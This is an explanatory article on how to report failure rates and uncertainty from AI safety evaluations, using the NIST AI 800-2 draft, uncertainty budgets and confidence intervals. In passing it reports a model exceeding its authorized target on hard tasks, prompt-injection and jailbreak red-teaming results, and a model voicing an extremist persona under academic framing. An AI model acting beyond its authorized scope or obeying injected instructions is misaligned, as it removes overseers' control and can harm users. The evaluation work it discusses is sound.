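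In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), which is separate from its AI 800-3 report on statistical models. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invites comments until March 31. The guide is for staff who run evaluations, but NIST expects buyers of AI systems to benefit too.

According to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft advises evaluators to account for randomness both in the model's responses and in the choice of test items. It also advises them to recognize that the prompt format and test environment can add variation that the statistical analysis leaves out. The draft suggests publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualifying any claims based on those results.

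The Princeton researchers would also have evaluators report how severe the failures were. This is sensible for harmful outputs, because six answers that omit a medical warning and six sets of working instructions for a weapon give the same failure rate of 0.30 percent.

STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is also voluntary. Kaur offers a more statistical template for tests that find no failures, with 22 fields for each category of harm. Many fields, such as the exact counts and the number of responses per prompt, need no new work, but some do. For example, a team that reports a failed attack campaign should also report how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish this figure.

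Filling in 22 fields for each of the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's test would take 352 entries per model. That might suit an appendix for regulators, but most readers need something much shorter.

### An uncertainty budget

Measurement laboratories use an uncertainty budget to track many sources of error. The NIST draft draws on this practice through an older NIST guide, Technical Note 1900. The person preparing a budget states the quantity being measured, lists every possible source of error, and gives each one a standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the error it could cause.

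The budget also records where each figure came from. A "Type A" estimate comes from statistical analysis of repeated observations. A "Type B" estimate comes from other information, such as a manufacturer's specification, earlier studies or expert judgment. Type B estimates aren't necessarily worse, but readers need to know that the test itself didn't produce them. If the sources are independent and their errors simply add together, the combined standard uncertainty is

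$$u=\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+\cdots+u_k^2}.$$

In the running example, the measured quantity is the probability that the tested version's response to a random prompt from the pool meets the written definition of harm. Suppose reviewers read all 6 flagged responses and agree that they are harmful. They also read 500 randomly chosen responses from the 1,994 that the judge passed, and find none that are harmful.

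Some of the 6 failures might be borderline. Suppose the testers think, from experience with similar reviews, that another careful panel would count between 5 and 7. One failure changes the rate by 0.05 percentage points. If all errors up to that size in either direction are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is $0.05/\sqrt3$, or about 0.03 points.

| Source of uncertainty | Evidence | Type | Standard uncertainty (percentage points) |
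|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts and randomness in responses | 6 failures in 2,000 | A | 0.12 |
| Failures the judge missed | None in 500 passed responses | A, with a uniform prior | 0.20 |
| Borderline responses | Experience with earlier reviews | B | 0.03 |
| False alarms by the judge | Reviewers read all 6 flagged responses | None needed | 0 |
| Dependence between prompts | Testers drew each prompt separately | None needed | 0 |

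The combined standard uncertainty is about 0.24 points. Laboratories often double this figure to get an interval with roughly 95 percent coverage, but here that would give 0.30 ± 0.47 percent, which includes negative failure rates. Doubling assumes a roughly symmetrical distribution, but missed failures can only raise the rate.

A better method is to draw a plausible value for each source at random, add them, and repeat many times. With uniform priors for the flagged and missed failures, the middle 95 percent of the totals runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 percent. This is a credible interval, and its upper limit is well above the exact interval's 0.65 percent because it includes failures that the judge may have missed. Good evidence that the judge rarely misses failures would narrow the range.

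Missed failures are the largest source of uncertainty in the budget, so the testers should have people read more of the passed responses before they run more prompts. If reviewers read all 1,994 and found no missed failures, that source would disappear.

An uncertainty budget covers only the sources of uncertainty that someone thought to list, and it applies only to the stated quantity. The hospital's patients might ask different questions from those in the evaluation, and the supplier might retrain the model. A small combined uncertainty is no evidence about either possibility, so the report has to mention them separately.

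### What to report

A report on a failure rate should contain the following, in this order:

1. Name the exact version and the date of the test. Include the instructions, settings and filters, since Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses was 5.33 percent through the API and 0.47 percent on claude.ai.
2. Define the target quantity in one sentence, including the rule for what counts as harmful.
3. Describe where the prompts came from and how the testers chose them. A random draw from a pool, a handwritten set and a collection of cases that defeated earlier models support different conclusions.
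4. Give the number of failures and the number of trials as whole numbers, in the same unit. Add the number of responses per prompt if it is more than one.
5. Give the interval with its method and level, and state whether it has one side or two.
6. Report the judge's error rates on responses from this test, or how many flagged and passed responses people checked and what they found.
7. Describe any dependence between trials, such as the number of templates or scenarios and the correlation within them.
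8. List the main things the interval leaves out, starting with the one most likely to change a reader's decision. If this version was the best of several, include how many the developer tried.
9. State which changes would make the result out of date.

The last item can matter within weeks. Anthropic dated its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 September 1, 2026, and released their successors on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A customer who switched that day needed new results after ten weeks.

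When trials are dependent, Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the original counts and an interval from a model that allows for the dependence, such as a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. Applying the exact formula to an effective sample size is only a rough approximation, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. The interval of 0.07 to 0.85 percent for prompts built from templates was calculated this way. This approximation is good enough for a reader checking someone else's result, but testers who have the full data should fit the model.

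### Three sentences to rewrite

"The model is 99.7 percent safe" treats the share of responses that passed one test as a property of the model. A reader could take it to mean that 99.7 percent of users are safe, or that the model avoids 99.7 percent of possible harms. A better version is:

*In a test of 2,000 prompts drawn at random from the stated pool, the judge labeled 6 of version 4.2's responses harmful (0.30 percent, exact 95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.65 percent).*

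Reporting failures instead of successes also makes large differences easier to see. Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about 11 times as often through the API as on claude.ai, which is hard to see from its harmless scores of 94.67 and 99.53 percent. OpenAI reports that resistance to hostile instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which means the rate of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18.

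"We are 95 percent sure" leaves out what the writer is sure of and where the 95 percent comes from. If it comes from a confidence interval, the writer can explain the method:

*The interval comes from a method that contains the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated samples.*

If the writer wants to give a probability for this particular rate, the sentence needs the prior:

*Starting from a uniform prior, there is a 95 percent probability that version 4.2's failure rate on this pool is between 0.14 and 0.65 percent.*

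Arawjo considers the distinction mostly irrelevant to practical decisions. It can matter when the reader has strong evidence from earlier releases, and naming the prior takes only a few words.

"No failures were found" leaves out how hard anyone looked. With 2,000 prompts, the sentence should be:

*Testers found no failures in 2,000 independent prompts, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.15 percent on the failure rate.*

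The GPT-6 Astra launch page shows why the number of test cases matters. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. If the test had 50 independent cases, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 5.8 percent, and with 1,000 it would be about 0.3 percent. Either would be a great improvement, but a company planning to run thousands of agents would want to know which bound applied.

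The choice of trial unit can matter even more than the count. Anthropic reports that the testing company 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1 without producing anything that could be weaponized. If every prompt was an independent trial, the upper bound on the failure rate per prompt is about 0.045 percent. If the prompts instead formed 67 attack campaigns of 100 prompts each, the upper bound on the failure rate per campaign is about 4.4 percent.

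### A complete statement

A full statement for the running example, with the reviewers' checks from the budget, could read as follows:

> On November 3, 2026, testers ran version 4.2, with its standard instructions, settings and filters, once on each of 2,000 prompts drawn independently at random from the pool described in Appendix A. The judge labeled 6 responses harmful, or 0.30 percent (exact 95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.65 percent). Reviewers confirmed all 6 and found no failures in 500 of the responses that the judge had passed, so the judge may have missed failures in up to 0.6 percent of passed responses (95 percent upper bound). The result applies to single questions from this pool, not to longer conversations, persistent attackers or other groups of users. Any change to the weights, instructions, settings or filters requires a new assessment.

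The statement gives a separate bound for failures the judge may have missed, instead of including them in the main interval. Readers can then recalculate the interval from the counts and decide how much to worry about the possible misses. The combined range of 0.2 to 1.1 percent could go in the appendix with the priors used to calculate it.

### Will anyone read it?

A busy hospital manager may read only the first number. Surveys of researchers suggest that many people who did reach the interval would misinterpret it. More caveats could make this worse, because readers can't tell which warning matters in a long list that gives them all equal weight.

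The report can open with a summary as short as "6 of 2,000 test responses were harmful", which is harder to misread than "99.7 percent safe". The full statement of uncertainty can come next, with the uncertainty budget and other details in an appendix.

Charts can also show uncertainty. Arawjo recommends drawing the 95 percent interval as a solid block that fades out toward the limits of the 99 and 99.9 percent intervals. This discourages readers from treating values just outside the 95 percent interval as impossible. The design builds on 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from faded plots than from bar charts with ordinary error bars.

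Details can be useful even when few people read them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, gives an example in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's card for the two models stated that internal use of the model was not doubling the company's pace of AI research. The evaluator METR had just estimated the speedup at 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz pointed out that the interval included 2, and that 32 of METR's 100 repeated fits reached 2.

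METR's estimate was for a more advanced internal model, so Mowshowitz also had to argue that the two models were close in capability. Readers could follow and dispute that argument because the disclosures identified the model and gave the interval. If the disclosures had given only the figure of 1.88, the estimate would have seemed to support Anthropic.

### Attackers and trade secrets

Companies may worry that detailed reports will help attackers or competitors, and some details could. A successful jailbreak prompt is useful to an attacker, and the harmful answer it produced may also be dangerous. A breakdown by category can also reveal where a model is weak. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when a request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

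But publishing most items on the list carries little risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the testers used 2,000 prompts, applied the exact method and had people check 500 responses. Anthropic reported Gray Swan's success count, 2 of 200 queries, without printing the queries. A developer that withholds its counts on security grounds should therefore explain what an attacker could do with them.

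It is harder to decide whether to release full transcripts. The NIST draft treats releasing them as an emerging practice. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* supports this because the Princeton researchers found errors in transcripts, such as incorrect charges and refunds, that final scores would have hidden. But publishing transcripts of a harmful-output test could spread the attacks and would let developers train on the prompts, which would spoil them for later tests.

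Kaur suggests that independent bodies should hold test prompts under controlled access and assess whether an evaluation supports the claims based on it. Such a body could read the 6 failures, check that the 2,000 prompts were drawn at random from the pool, and publish its conclusion without releasing the failures or the prompts. Readers would have to trust that body, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.
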